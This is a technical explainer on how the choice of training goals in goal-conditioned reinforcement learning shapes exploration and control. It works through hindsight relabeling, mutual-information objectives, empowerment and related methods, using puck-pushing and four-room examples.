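# How the choice of training goals shapes what goal-reaching agents explore and learn to control

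## Goal-reaching agents and the goals they train on

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings, called the state, and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect more reward over an attempt, or episode. Usually there is only one reward function and therefore one task, so if a robot arm has learned to push a puck to the left edge of a table, its operator cannot tell it to push the puck to the right edge instead.

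A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs and acts to reach the goal, so the same network behaves differently when the goal changes. The appeal is that a policy trained once can then be commanded to reach any position. Training also requires thousands of goals, and in many methods the training procedure picks them itself. That choice shapes where the agent goes during training, and therefore what it experiences. It also shapes how much a command determines the outcome.

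### Goals, success and value

Moving a puck is a common test in this field. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a simulated arm strikes a puck so that it slides to targets beyond the arm's reach. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) keeps the puck within reach but gives the agent only camera images. The running example is a simpler version in which an arm pushes a puck around a rectangle of 30 by 20 centimetres and the agent knows the puck's coordinates. The rectangle is the same size as the puck area in the simulated pushing task in *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020).

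The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures achievement. For the puck, the description is a target position, and the function usually just checks whether the puck is within a set distance of it. In the robotics tasks released with *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018), the reward is 0 when the object lies within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. The robotics paper *ACDC* (2026) still uses this form of reward. Researchers call it sparse because every miss gets the same reward, however close it is to the target.

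The test needs a mapping from each state to the goal it achieves, because the full state includes joint angles, velocities and the puck's rotation, while the goal specifies only the puck's position. Here the mapping returns the puck's coordinates. Success does not depend on anything the mapping discards, so the arm can finish in any posture. The mapping also supplies an achieved goal for every state the agent visits.

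The goal-conditioned value function, written Q(s, a, g), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy towards goal g. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced networks that take the goal as an input, and showed that their estimates can generalize to goals not seen in training. Algorithms usually multiply rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.98 and the puck reaches its target on the tenth action and stays there. The agent receives nine penalties of −1, which total about −8.3 after discounting. If the puck never arrived, the discounted total would approach −1/(1 − 0.98), or −50. A value near zero therefore means the goal is close, and a value near −50 means it is out of reach for this policy.

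That is one of two interpretations of the value that *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) distinguishes: a measure of the steps needed to reach the goal, or a scaled probability of being there in future. A small change in the reward can make the second interpretation exact. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) give a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the goal, end the episode immediately and do not discount, so the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal within the time limit.

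### How one transition teaches about many goals

Sparse rewards are easy to specify but hard to learn from. An untrained arm almost never pushes the puck to the commanded spot, so almost every reward is −1, which gives the agent little information. The usual remedy depends on off-policy algorithms, which can improve the current policy using experience from another policy, such as an older version of itself. These algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer, recording the state, action, next state, goal and reward for each.

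To learn from an entry, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a, g) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next action a′. The goal g enters through the reward r and through the value function. It does not enter through s′. The commanded goal influenced which action the arm took, but once the arm had moved, friction and momentum acted on the puck in the same way whatever the command had been. One can therefore take the stored transition, put a different goal in place of g, recompute the reward and learn from the result.

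With positions measured in centimetres from the centre of the table, the procedure sets the goal (12, 6). On the last step of the episode, the puck slides to (6, −1), about 9 centimetres from the goal. The tolerance is 5 centimetres, so the stored reward is −1. Relabelling the transition with the goal (6, −1) changes the reward to 0, making the same push an example of success. The goal (8, 2) also makes it a success, because it is less than 4 centimetres from the puck, while (−10, 5) leaves it a failure. Nair and colleagues point out that a single transition can yield potentially unlimited training examples in this way. In practice, the method only requires a reward function that the learner can call again with a new goal, which Plappert and colleagues built into the interface of their tasks.

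The argument fully holds when the replacement goal is independent of how the transition turned out. If a procedure picks the goal because the transition led to it, a lucky result will look like a skilful one in a sufficiently random environment. Plappert and colleagues raised this problem themselves but said they had not seen it in practice.

On-policy algorithms learn only from fresh experience of the current policy, so they do not have this freedom in any simple form. Some designers use them anyway. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses start and goal pairs for each attempt but trains with the on-policy algorithm PPO, because PPO scales to thousands of simulated environments running in parallel. When simulation can supply so much experience, learning more from each transition matters less.

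### Four distributions of goals

When the goal in an update can differ from the goal the agent pursued, "the goals it trains on" is ambiguous. Four distributions need to be distinguished, and much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating two of them.

The behavioural goal distribution is the distribution of goals the agent pursues while collecting experience. For the puck, these goals are the positions the procedure sets at the start of each episode, perhaps spread evenly over the rectangle.

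The achieved goal distribution covers the positions the puck actually reaches. Early in training it differs greatly from the distribution of commanded goals, because a clumsy arm misses the puck and leaves it at the starting point, however varied the commands are. The achieved distribution also depends on whether it is measured from the current policy or from the replay buffer. The current policy may have learned to reach every corner while the buffer, full of early failures, still holds mostly positions near the start. Papers also differ on which states they count. *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) includes every state the agent visits. Pong and colleagues develop their theory for the final state of an episode, but fit their goal model to all visited states because that worked well.

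The relabeled goal distribution consists of the goals attached to stored transitions when the agent uses them for an update. In a common setting of hindsight experience replay, one update in five keeps the original goal, and the other four use a position that the puck reached later in the same episode. The value function therefore trains mostly on goals that the arm was not pursuing during the episode.

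The desired goal distribution is the distribution of goals the agent will be tested on. It might be uniform over the rectangle or concentrated on a single corner. Sometimes it is unspecified, for example when an agent trains before its users have decided what they want.

Papers define and name goals differently. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) separates desired, achieved and behavioural goals, but lists hindsight relabeling among the reasons why a behavioural goal may differ from the desired one. This obscures a useful distinction between the goal pursued during an episode and the goal assigned afterwards, since relabeling happens after the episode and cannot change what the agent pursued. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) avoids this problem by calling the goal sampled before the attempt the "original goal".

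Recent methods deliberately separate the goals used to collect data from those used for learning. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent keeps a pool of 512 recently visited states. Every 25 steps, it draws a few of them at random and picks one as the target for data collection, using a learned score that compares each with the final goal. It then trains the policy on goals taken from states reached later in the stored trajectories. At deployment, the policy receives the requested goal directly, without the pool.

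### A template for the methods

Pitis and colleagues describe goal-reaching agents with a template that has three functions to fill in, SELECT, REWARD and RELABEL. Training alternates between collecting experience and updating the networks. At the start of each episode, SELECT, the goal sampler, returns the behavioural goal. During the episode, REWARD scores each transition against that goal. When the algorithm later draws a batch from the buffer, RELABEL may replace the goals and recompute the rewards to match, so it determines the relabeled goal distribution.

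The most important methods here that fit the template are hindsight experience replay (HER), from Andrychowicz and colleagues; reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), from Nair and colleagues; Skew-Fit, from Pong and colleagues; maximum entropy goal achievement (MEGA), from Pitis and colleagues; and GoalGAN, from Florensa and colleagues. RIG and Skew-Fit use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and can generate new ones. GoalGAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce examples that a second network accepts.

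| Method | SELECT (goal pursued) | REWARD | RELABEL (goal in the update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HER | Goal from the environment | Sparse: 0 within tolerance, −1 otherwise | Goals reached later in the same episode, plus some originals |
| RIG | Sample from a generative model of past states | Negative distance between learned codes | Half from the generative model, half from later in the episode |
| Skew-Fit | Sample from past states, with extra weight on rare ones | As in RIG | Samples from the reweighted states, plus goals from later in the episode |
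| MEGA | Past achieved goal in a sparsely visited region | Sparse, as in HER | Mixture of originals, later goals from the episode, and stored desired, achieved and behavioural goals |
| GoalGAN | Goal of intermediate difficulty from a generator, plus some older goals | 1 on reaching the goal, 0 otherwise | None |

Accounts differ on the proportions Skew-Fit uses when relabeling goals. Pitis and colleagues list an even split between the goal model and later goals, whereas the appendix to *Skew-Fit* gives 50 per cent and 30 per cent for its implementation. Anyone reproducing the method should check the code first.

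HER's row needs the most care because people often mistake HER for a way for agents to set their own goals. HER normally takes its behavioural goals from the environment and chooses only the relabeled ones. If the environment always sets the far corner of a table as the goal, a robot arm trained with HER pursues that corner in every episode. Relabeling changes the arm's movements only indirectly, by helping the policy learn more from its failures. The name can also be confusing in comparisons. When Pitis and colleagues plot a baseline called "HER", the label refers to its SELECT rule, which is to command the desired goals, but all the rival samplers they implemented, including MEGA, also use hindsight relabeling.

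Methods commonly leave SELECT unchanged. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) observes that most goal-conditioned methods still assume a fixed and often uniform distribution of goals, even though some of those goals will be trivial, redundant or impossible to reach. A fixed distribution is also a choice of sampler, and it has its own effects.

### Entropy and mutual information

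Comparing samplers requires some way to measure spread and some way to measure obedience to a command. Information theory has a quantity for each.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before one sees it. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes it as the average information needed to determine the value of a random quantity, greatest when all values are equally likely and least when one value is certain. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. The entropy of the puck's position can be calculated the same way by dividing the table into 24 squares, each 5 centimetres wide. A puck that ends up in each square equally often has an entropy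 of log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and a puck that never leaves its starting square has an entropy of zero.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the first minus the entropy that remains once the second is known, and it is zero when the two are independent. Suppose a machine receives a command, heads or tails with equal probability, and then puts a coin on the table. If the machine ignores the command and tosses the coin fairly, the result has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for a coin, but the mutual information between command and result is zero. If the coin always matches the command, the entropy is still 1 bit, and the mutual information is also 1 bit. If it matches nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

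If we command the perfectly obedient machine to produce heads every time, the result never varies, so its entropy and its mutual information with the command are both zero, even though the machine is just as obedient as before. For a goal-reaching agent, the entropy of the reached states measures coverage, while the mutual information between goals and reached states reflects control only to the extent that the goals vary enough to reveal it. Pong and colleagues therefore choose this mutual information as the quantity to maximise.

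*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) notes that the goal distribution does not affect the true goal-conditioned values. For a given policy, the true value of heading for a far corner is the same whether training sets that corner as a goal often or never. But a real agent has only estimates of those values, fitted to a finite buffer, and the choice of goals determines what enters the buffer and which goals the network is trained on. Two samplers with the same reward function can therefore train quite different agents if one chooses rare positions as goals and the other chooses familiar ones, so each choice of goals in effect rewards something that is not in the reward function.

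## Deriving the objective that a goal sampler implies

The implicit reward of a goal sampler can be derived from the joint distribution of the goal G that the sampler sets and the state S in which the episode ends. G follows the behavioural goal distribution. S follows the achieved goal distribution of the current policy, not that of the replay buffer (MEGA counts the buffer for an off-policy reason discussed later). To keep the algebra simple, we assume that goals and states are the same kind of thing, as when both are puck positions.

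### One quantity, split two ways

The sampler supplies p(g). The policy and the environment together supply p(s | g), the chance of ending in s when the command is g. Mutual information compares how often each pair occurs with how often it would occur if outcomes ignored commands:

I(S; G) = Σ p(g, s) log [ p(g, s) / (p(g) p(s)) ].

Writing the joint probability as p(g) p(s | g) cancels p(g), and what remains averages to H(S) − H(S | G). Writing it as p(s) p(g | s) cancels p(s) instead and leaves H(G) − H(G | S). So

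H(S) − H(S | G) = I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

Pong and colleagues build Skew-Fit on this identity. H(S) is coverage. H(S | G) is the uncertainty about the puck's final position once the command is known, so a low value indicates control. H(G) is the diversity of the commands. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about the command once the final position is known. A low value also indicates control, but the two conditional entropies are not interchangeable. If the arm never touches the puck, the puck stays in the centre every time and H(S | G) is zero, the best possible score. H(G | S) is then equal to H(G), the worst possible score, because the final position gives no information about the command.

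The right-hand split is more useful for building algorithms because a designer can choose H(G), but cannot directly set H(S), which depends on physics and on a partly trained policy.

### What a fixed sampler leaves to train

If the sampler stays fixed, H(G) is constant, so training can raise the mutual information only by lowering H(G | S), that is, by improving control. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues, 2018) introduces DISCERN, an agent that learns to reach states it sees as images. The paper drops the goal-entropy term from the agent's objective because neither the policy nor the learned reward affects it. However, DISCERN draws its goals from a buffer of past observations whose contents change as the agent explores, so the entropy does change during training, although the objective doesn't control how.

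Coverage can still grow under a fixed sampler, because the puck ends up in more places as the arm learns to follow varied commands. But H(G | S) cannot be negative when there are finitely many goals, so the mutual information cannot exceed H(G). If a policy's outcome depends only on the command, its coverage H(S) cannot exceed H(G) either. For example, if the sampler commands only the 12 squares on the left of the 24 used earlier, a policy that always reaches the commanded square gets log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits of coverage, out of a possible 4.6. Random slips might scatter the puck further, but whatever they add to H(S) beyond that limit they also add to H(S | G), so they cannot raise the mutual information above the limit.

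Coverage therefore enters the objective through the choice of sampler, and Pong and colleagues criticize several earlier methods for ignoring the H(G) term. Whether the policy itself learns to seek out new states is a separate question, covered later.

### Ordinary goal-reaching as a lower bound

To lower H(G | S) directly, an algorithm would need the posterior p(g | s), the probability of each possible command given the outcome. Computing it means accounting for every route by which the policy could have arrived at s. The usual way round this is to substitute another distribution, q(g | s), which the designer either chooses or trains. The average of log p(g | s) − log q(g | s) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between distributions that is never negative. Hence

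I(S; G) ≥ H(G) + E[log q(G | S)],

and the gap between the two sides is exactly the average mismatch. With the sampler fixed, raising the right-hand side is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward for ending in s under command g is log q(g | s).

Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed what happens when q is a Gaussian, a bell curve, centred on the reached state with a fixed width σ. Its logarithm is

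log q(g | s) = −‖g − s‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

which is the negative squared distance to the goal, a standard goal-reaching reward. (The equation in the body of their paper lacks the factor of a half, which their appendix keeps. With σ fixed it only rescales the reward.) So an engineer who rewards an arm for bringing the puck closer to its target is already maximising a lower bound on mutual information, with a posterior that nobody trained.

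The sparse reward of 0 or −1 matches less exactly. A posterior with one density inside the tolerance and a lower one outside gives the same two levels, apart from corrections near the edge of the table. Pong and colleagues argue more generally that a perfect policy ends every episode at its goal, so the outcome identifies the command and H(G | S) is zero. This argument applies to any goal-reaching method, but only at the optimum, so it does not establish that each training step lowers H(G | S).

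Choi and colleagues accept that a fixed posterior generally gives a very loose bound. Suppose the goals are uniform over the 30 by 20 centimetre rectangle and σ is 5 centimetres. If the puck lands exactly on every goal, the bound is about 1.9 bits, while the true mutual information is unlimited, because exact positions on a continuous table can carry any number of bits. If the puck never leaves the centre, the bound is about −1.2 bits, while the true value is zero. Choi and colleagues still value the fixed posterior because it keeps the reward function the same throughout training, which they credit for the stability of goal-conditioned methods.

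The fixed Gaussian also has an advantage at the start of training. Levy, Rammohan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hierarchical Empowerment* that a learned posterior can't distinguish between commands when they all still lead to much the same place. It gives every command a similarly low reward, so the policy barely changes, and so the posterior barely changes either. The fixed Gaussian gives higher rewards for ending nearer the commanded goal from the first episode.

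### What the fixed posterior adds

Mutual information on its own depends only on whether different goals lead to different outcomes, not on which goal leads to which outcome. For example, an agent that goes to room 2 when sent to room 1, to room 3 when sent to room 2, and so on, returning to room 1 when sent to the last room, never reaches its goal but still gets the maximum score.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Their goals belong to a person whom a machine assists, but the same algebra applies here. In their smallest case, the person has two equally likely goals and attains the intended one 90 per cent of the time. The other attempts end in a failure that looks the same for both goals, so the information between goal and outcome is 0.9 bits.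 If someone rewires the interface so that each goal produces the outcome intended for the other, the information is still 0.9 bits but the success rate is zero. High information therefore doesn't guarantee success, although a high success rate does guarantee some information. With two equally likely goals, a 90 per cent success rate implies at least 0.53 bits, whatever the failures look like.

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) observes that any mapping between commands and states can also satisfy the mutual-information objective, regardless of how far the agent travels. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme form of this: an environment can offer any number of distinguishable behaviours whose outcomes all lie within an arbitrarily small region. A robot could therefore achieve high mutual information through tiny movements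 that differ only slightly from one another.

The Gaussian posterior ties each goal to the state it specifies, which the mutual information does not do. The agent that goes one room too far around the building therefore receives a large penalty in every episode. This penalty lowers the bound without changing the true mutual information. The width σ also sets the scale at which differences between goals matter, since two goals much closer together than σ earn almost the same reward for the same outcome.

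This is why the sampler deserves more attention in goal-reaching than in skill discovery, where the agent learns behaviours indexed by arbitrary codes. Ji and colleagues show that fixing a uniform distribution over such codes loses nothing, because the policy can reassign them. If one behaviour deserves half the practice, half the codes can come to mean that behaviour. A goal-conditioned policy with a fixed posterior cannot make other positions on the table mean the top left corner, so if that corner needs more practice, the sampler has to command it more often.

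### Four rooms

Suppose an agent in a four-room building goes to room 1 or room 2 when told to, but ends up in room 2 when told to go to room 3 or room 4. A given goal always leads to the same room, so H(S | G) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S).

| Goals commanded | Policy | H(G) | H(G \| S) | I(S; G) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 only | Current | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
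| Rooms 1 and 2 equally | Current | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| All four equally | Current | 2 | 1.19 | 0.81 bits | 50% |
| All four equally | All mastered | 2 | 0 | 2 bits | 100% |
| All four equally | Each goal leads to the next room | 2 | 0 | 2 bits | 0% |

Commanding only room 1 gives zero mutual information, for the same reason that commanding only heads did with the coin machine. Adding room 2 raises it to 1 bit. Adding rooms 3 and 4 as well doubles the entropy of the commands, from 1 bit to 2, but lowers the mutual information. The agent now ends up in room 2 three times out of four, so H(S) is ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3), or 0.81 bits. Equivalently, an observer who finds the agent in room 2 cannot tell which of three commands sent it there, and this ambiguity removes ¾ log₂ 3, or 1.19 bits, which is more than the 1 bit that the extra commands added.

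More diverse goals can therefore lower the objective until the agent gets better at reaching them. Suppose in this example that, with practice, the agent reaches the right room on some fraction of its attempts at goals 3 and 4 and still ends in room 2 on the rest. That fraction only has to exceed about 23 per cent for the four-room sampler to score higher on the objective than the two-room sampler.

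However, a procedure that greedily keeps whichever goals give the most information under the current policy would prefer rooms 1 and 2 to an even spread over the building. The agent would never practise the other two rooms, so it would never gain the second bit of information. Methods that raise H(G) regardless in effect lower the score now so that the agent gets this practice.

Pong and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theory by assuming that the entropy of the reached states is at least that of the goals. Otherwise, a policy could ignore its commands and stay in one place. The agent above violates this assumption, since its outcomes have 0.81 bits of entropy and its goals have 2. Levy and colleagues raise the objection against both Skew-Fit and MEGA. They argue that in stochastic environments, an agent will visit many states that it cannot reach on demand, and as these enter the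 pool of goals, H(G | S) grows along with H(G). They therefore expect such methods to scale poorly to realistic settings. They did not run either method to check this prediction, but the arithmetic behind it is sound.

### The best sampler and the one in use

All the figures so far belong to a particular sampler. Empowerment is what remains after choosing the best one:

max over p(g) of I(S; G).

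In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of a channel whose inputs are commands and whose outputs are states. It measures how many commands could in principle lead the agent to distinguishable outcomes from a given starting state. For the agent in the four rooms, the capacity is 1 bit because only two outcomes ever occur. Choosing the four goals equally often gives only 0.81 bits.

Papers differ on whether the policy is also free to vary. Levy and colleagues take the maximum over both the goals and the policy, which makes empowerment a property of the environment. On that definition, the four-room building offers 2 bits even before the agent has learned anything, provided a well-trained agent could reach every room in time. Ji and colleagues call the maximum "potential empowerment" and the value that a particular policy achieves with uniformly drawn commands "effective empowerment".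 They complain that recent work sometimes conflates the two. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) notes that in skill discovery, the full optimisation would yield a best distribution over skills, but earlier methods fix that distribution and train only the policy.

Capacity also ignores labels in the way described above. In the four rooms, any sampler that gives goal 1 half the weight attains the full bit, whether the other half goes to goal 2, which the agent reaches, or to goal 3, which it always misses.

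The gap widens when the channel starts from actions, as in the original definition of empowerment, because an agent can influence many things that aren't part of any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals and a board of seven switches, over three steps. The capacity is 9 bits if the switches work and every route to a goal is blocked, but 3.7 bits if the goals are open and the switches are frozen, so a designer maximising capacity would choose the version in which the agent can't reach any goal.

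That case is contrived, so they also simulated 1,000 random 50-state environments in which every outcome was a possible goal and a simulated person always took the best action for the goal. Average capacity was 0.585 bits, of which uniformly drawn goals realised 0.497. The gap is modest, but the same state had both the highest capacity and the highest realised information in only 58 per cent of the environments. Someone who uses empowerment to find where an agent has most control over its goals will therefore often pick the wrong state, even with no distracting switches.

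### Growing the goal space with the policy's reach

A hand-set range of goals is likely to be too small or too large to reach the maximum. If it is too small, the agent learns fewer behaviours than it could. If it is too large, many goals lead to the same outcomes, as with rooms 3 and 4. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (Levy et al.) keeps the fixed Gaussian posterior but adjusts the range during training, by training the goal distribution alongside the policy to maximise the same bound.

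Goals are displacements from the starting state, drawn uniformly from a box. A network looks at the starting state and returns the centre and half-width of the box along each dimension. Training alternates between two steps. First the policy practises on goals inside the box and just beyond it. Then the box shifts, grows or shrinks so as to increase

H(G) + E[log q(G | S)],

where the entropy term rewards a larger box and the second term rewards a box full of goals that the policy can reach. A further network learns to predict how close the policy will come for a given box and goal, and the gradient of that prediction indicates which way to move the sides.

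A one-dimensional example illustrates where the box stops growing. Suppose σ is 2 centimetres and the policy hits any target up to 10 centimetres from the start in either direction, stopping at 10 when the target is further off. Widening the box from a half-width of 5 centimetres to 10 adds one bit of entropy without causing any misses. Past 10, misses reduce the total, slowly at first because the Gaussian penalises small errors only lightly, and the total peaks at a half-width of just under 13 centimetres. The box therefore settles a little outside the policy's current reach. If practice on the outer goals extends that reach, the best box grows too. The greedy procedure in the four rooms had no such margin because it gave no partial credit for failures.

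Levy and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking robots, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half cheetah". Their baseline was a modified version of DIAYN, a skill-discovery method that fixes the distribution of skills and learns the posterior. After training without rewards, each agent had to use its skills to reach positions across an area the experimenters chose. The agents with growing goal boxes succeeded in the small versions of both environments, while DIAYN succeeded in neither. The spread of DIAYN's learned posterior did not shrink during training, which fits the explanation that its skills never became distinct enough to produce a useful reward. The comparison used the researchers' own tasks and four random seeds. It also changed the posterior and the goal distribution together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

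A single copy of the method was not enough for long journeys, so Levy and colleagues stack several. Each higher level acts by choosing goals from the box of the level below, and the time span grows exponentially with the number of levels. An ant with four levels learned to reach goals across an area of 800 by 800 units, and its longest trips took over 13 minutes. The largest area they cite from earlier work was 30 by 30, and it was only partly covered.

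The method depends on two conditions that many tasks do not meet. Reachable goals must form a solid region that a box can fill. Positions on open ground do, but valid camera images are scattered thinly among all possible arrays of pixels, so a box of pixel values would contain almost no valid images. The method also needs a simulator, chiefly for training the upper levels. The later *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) replaces the simulator with a simpler learned model that predicts compressed codes of future states. It also replaces the fixed posterior with posteriors trained to fit each candidate set of skills. Levy et al. report skill sets about as large as those of the leading method that uses a simulator.

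### How the success measure selects what to control

So far, the Gaussian posterior has had the same width in every direction. Choi and colleagues let the agent learn a separate width for each dimension of the goal, while keeping the Gaussian centred on the reached state. For each dimension, the reward then subtracts the squared miss divided by 2σ², and also subtracts log σ, which stops the widths from growing without limit. For a given policy, the bound is highest when σ² equals the mean squared miss in that dimension. The agent therefore learns smaller widths for the dimensions it controls well, so a miss of a given size is penalised more in those dimensions than in the rest.

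The paper tests this on a "windy point mass", a simulated object that the agent pushes along several independent axes while a random force disturbs some of them at every time step. In the two-dimensional version, the first axis was calm and the second had gusts of up to 40 units in either direction. The agent learned values of 0.368 for the calm axis and 1.648 for the windy one. The paper calls these values variances but writes them as σ, and its derived reward divides the distance on each axis by them. That formula penalizes a miss on the calm axis about 4.5 times as heavily as an equal miss on the windy axis. If the values are standard deviations and the misses are squared, the ratio is about 20.

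In a ten-dimensional version, the wind increased from zero on the first axis to a level that made the last axis almost uncontrollable. The agent with learned widths learned to reach its goals on the windless axis sooner than an agent with a constant width. Both agents had the same goals, but the different measure of success changed which part of each goal the agent learned to reach first. Goals on the windiest axis add to H(G) but add almost nothing to I(S; G), so when a reward treats all axes alike, much of the penalty is for misses that no policy could prevent.

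The experiment was small, and its wind was always present. A learned width responds only to the size of the misses, so it would also grow when the agent misses through inexperience. Suppose the robot arm's goal specified positions for both its hand and the puck. Early in training, the hand would get roughly to its target, but the puck rarely would. The learned width for the puck would grow, the puck's share of the reward would shrink, and the arm could settle into placing its hand accurately while leaving the puck alone. With a fixed width, or a fixed tolerance of 5 centimetres, the penalty for a stationary puck remains until the arm learns to push it.

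## Relabeling experience with goals that were reached

In hindsight experience replay (HER), the environment sets the goals the agent is told to reach, so HER has no direct effect on H(G). It can change where the agent goes only through the policy it trains.

### The algorithm and its four strategies

Andrychowicz and colleagues built HER as a loop around an off-policy algorithm:

1. The environment supplies a goal and a starting state, and the agent runs an episode with its current policy plus some random noise.
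2. The algorithm stores each transition with the commanded goal and the reward for that goal.
3. It picks extra goals from states the agent has reached and stores a copy of the transition for each one, with the reward recomputed.
4. It draws random batches from the replay buffer and updates the policy and value networks.

A replay strategy decides which goals the third step picks. Suppose the puck starts at (0, 0), passes through (3, 0) and stops at (6, −1). The transition that begins at (3, 0) might receive these labels:

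| Strategy | Source of the new goals | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| final | Last state of the episode | (6, −1) |
| future | k random later states of the same episode | (5, −1) |
| episode | k random states from anywhere in the same episode | (0, 0), which the puck has left |
| random | k random states from the whole of training | (−10, 5), from another episode |

With the final and future strategies, the puck later reaches the new goal, so every relabeled copy is part of a path that succeeds. The other two strategies often pick goals that the puck had already left or never approached, and those copies mostly record failures. For every strategy except final, k sets how many hindsight copies the buffer holds for each original transition.

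The future strategy tends to choose goals that the agent reached soon after the transition being relabelled. In an episode of 50 steps, a randomly chosen transition gets a goal about 13 steps ahead on average, and about 9 per cent of the time the goal is the very next state. The value function first becomes reliable on these easy cases, and later updates propagate what it has learned to states further from the goal.

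### What the original experiments found

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried HER on a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 per step until the string matches a target. DQN, a standard Q-learning network, solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 bits with it. A bonus for visiting new states would not help with 50 bits, because there are about 10¹⁵ possible strings. Nearly every state would be new, and the agent would still never come across the target. The network can learn from relabeled episodes which flips turn one string into another, and generalize to targets it has never reached.

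They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, to slide a puck to targets beyond the arm's reach, and to pick up a box and bring it to a point in the air. Without HER, the underlying algorithm, DDPG, solved none of these tasks, and adding a bonus for rarely visited states produced some progress only on sliding. With HER, the arm learned all three almost perfectly.

The choice of strategy mattered most for sliding. The final, future and episode strategies all nearly solved pushing and pick-and-place at every value of k, while the random strategy did worse. Only future nearly solved sliding, and it worked best with k at 4 or 8. Higher values reduced performance, which the researchers attributed to the shrinking share of original goals in the buffer.

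HER also helped when the arm was given the same goal in every episode, though it learned faster when the goals varied. With rewards based on distance, the arm solved none of the tasks, with or without HER. These rewards included the negative squared distance, which can be derived information-theoretically from a Gaussian posterior. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box at all, probably because the reward penalized clumsy pushes in the wrong direction more than doing nothing, which discouraged the exploration it needed.

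### Where the relabeled goals lie

Hindsight goals come from states the agent has already reached, so they cluster near the start early in training and spread outwards as the policy gets better at reaching the goals it is given. The goals get harder without anyone setting their difficulty, which Andrychowicz and colleagues call an implicit curriculum.

Relabeling may not produce the curriculum a user would want. *Hindsight Planner* (2024), which applies relabeling to a language model that plans a robot's actions, notes that training then maximises average performance over the tasks the agent happened to complete, instead of the tasks people will ask for. The paper warns that this can produce a suboptimal policy when data are scarce. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the mismatch would matter less, because the correct values for each goal don't depend on how often it comes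 up.

More data doesn't help with a state that the agent never visits. If the arm keeps missing the puck, every hindsight goal is the puck's starting position. Every relabeled transition then counts as a success whatever the arm did, so the agent learns nothing about pushing. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, tracked the share of episodes in which the achieved goal differed between the first and last states. This share often rose before the success rate did.

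HER therefore needs something else to produce the first contact. For pick-and-place, Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half the training episodes from it. They later found that this was unnecessary if they placed some of the commanded goals on the table and the rest in the air. Presumably the arm learned from the table goals how to handle the box before having to lift it. Changing the behavioural goal distribution thus solved a problem that relabeling could not. On longer tasks, HER can fail altogether because of the same limit, which is the starting point for MEGA.

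### Replaying rare outcomes more often

If the reached goals cluster near the start, an obvious remedy is to replay the unusual ones more often. Zhao, Sun and Tresp (2019), in *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with no information about its future goals should learn evenly from everything it has achieved. Their objective multiplies each episode's return by log(1/p), where p is the probability of that episode's sequence of achieved goals in the replay buffer. This weight has no upper limit, so an extremely rare episode could dominate training. They therefore replace it with 1 − p, which amounts to replaying episodes with probability

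q ∝ p(1 − p).

Suppose 80 per cent of stored episodes leave the puck in the centre, 10 per cent move it left and 10 per cent move it right. Under q, the shares become 47, 26.5 and 26.5 per cent, and the entropy rises from 0.92 to 1.53 bits. An outcome that is absent from the stored episodes (p = 0) still has q = 0.

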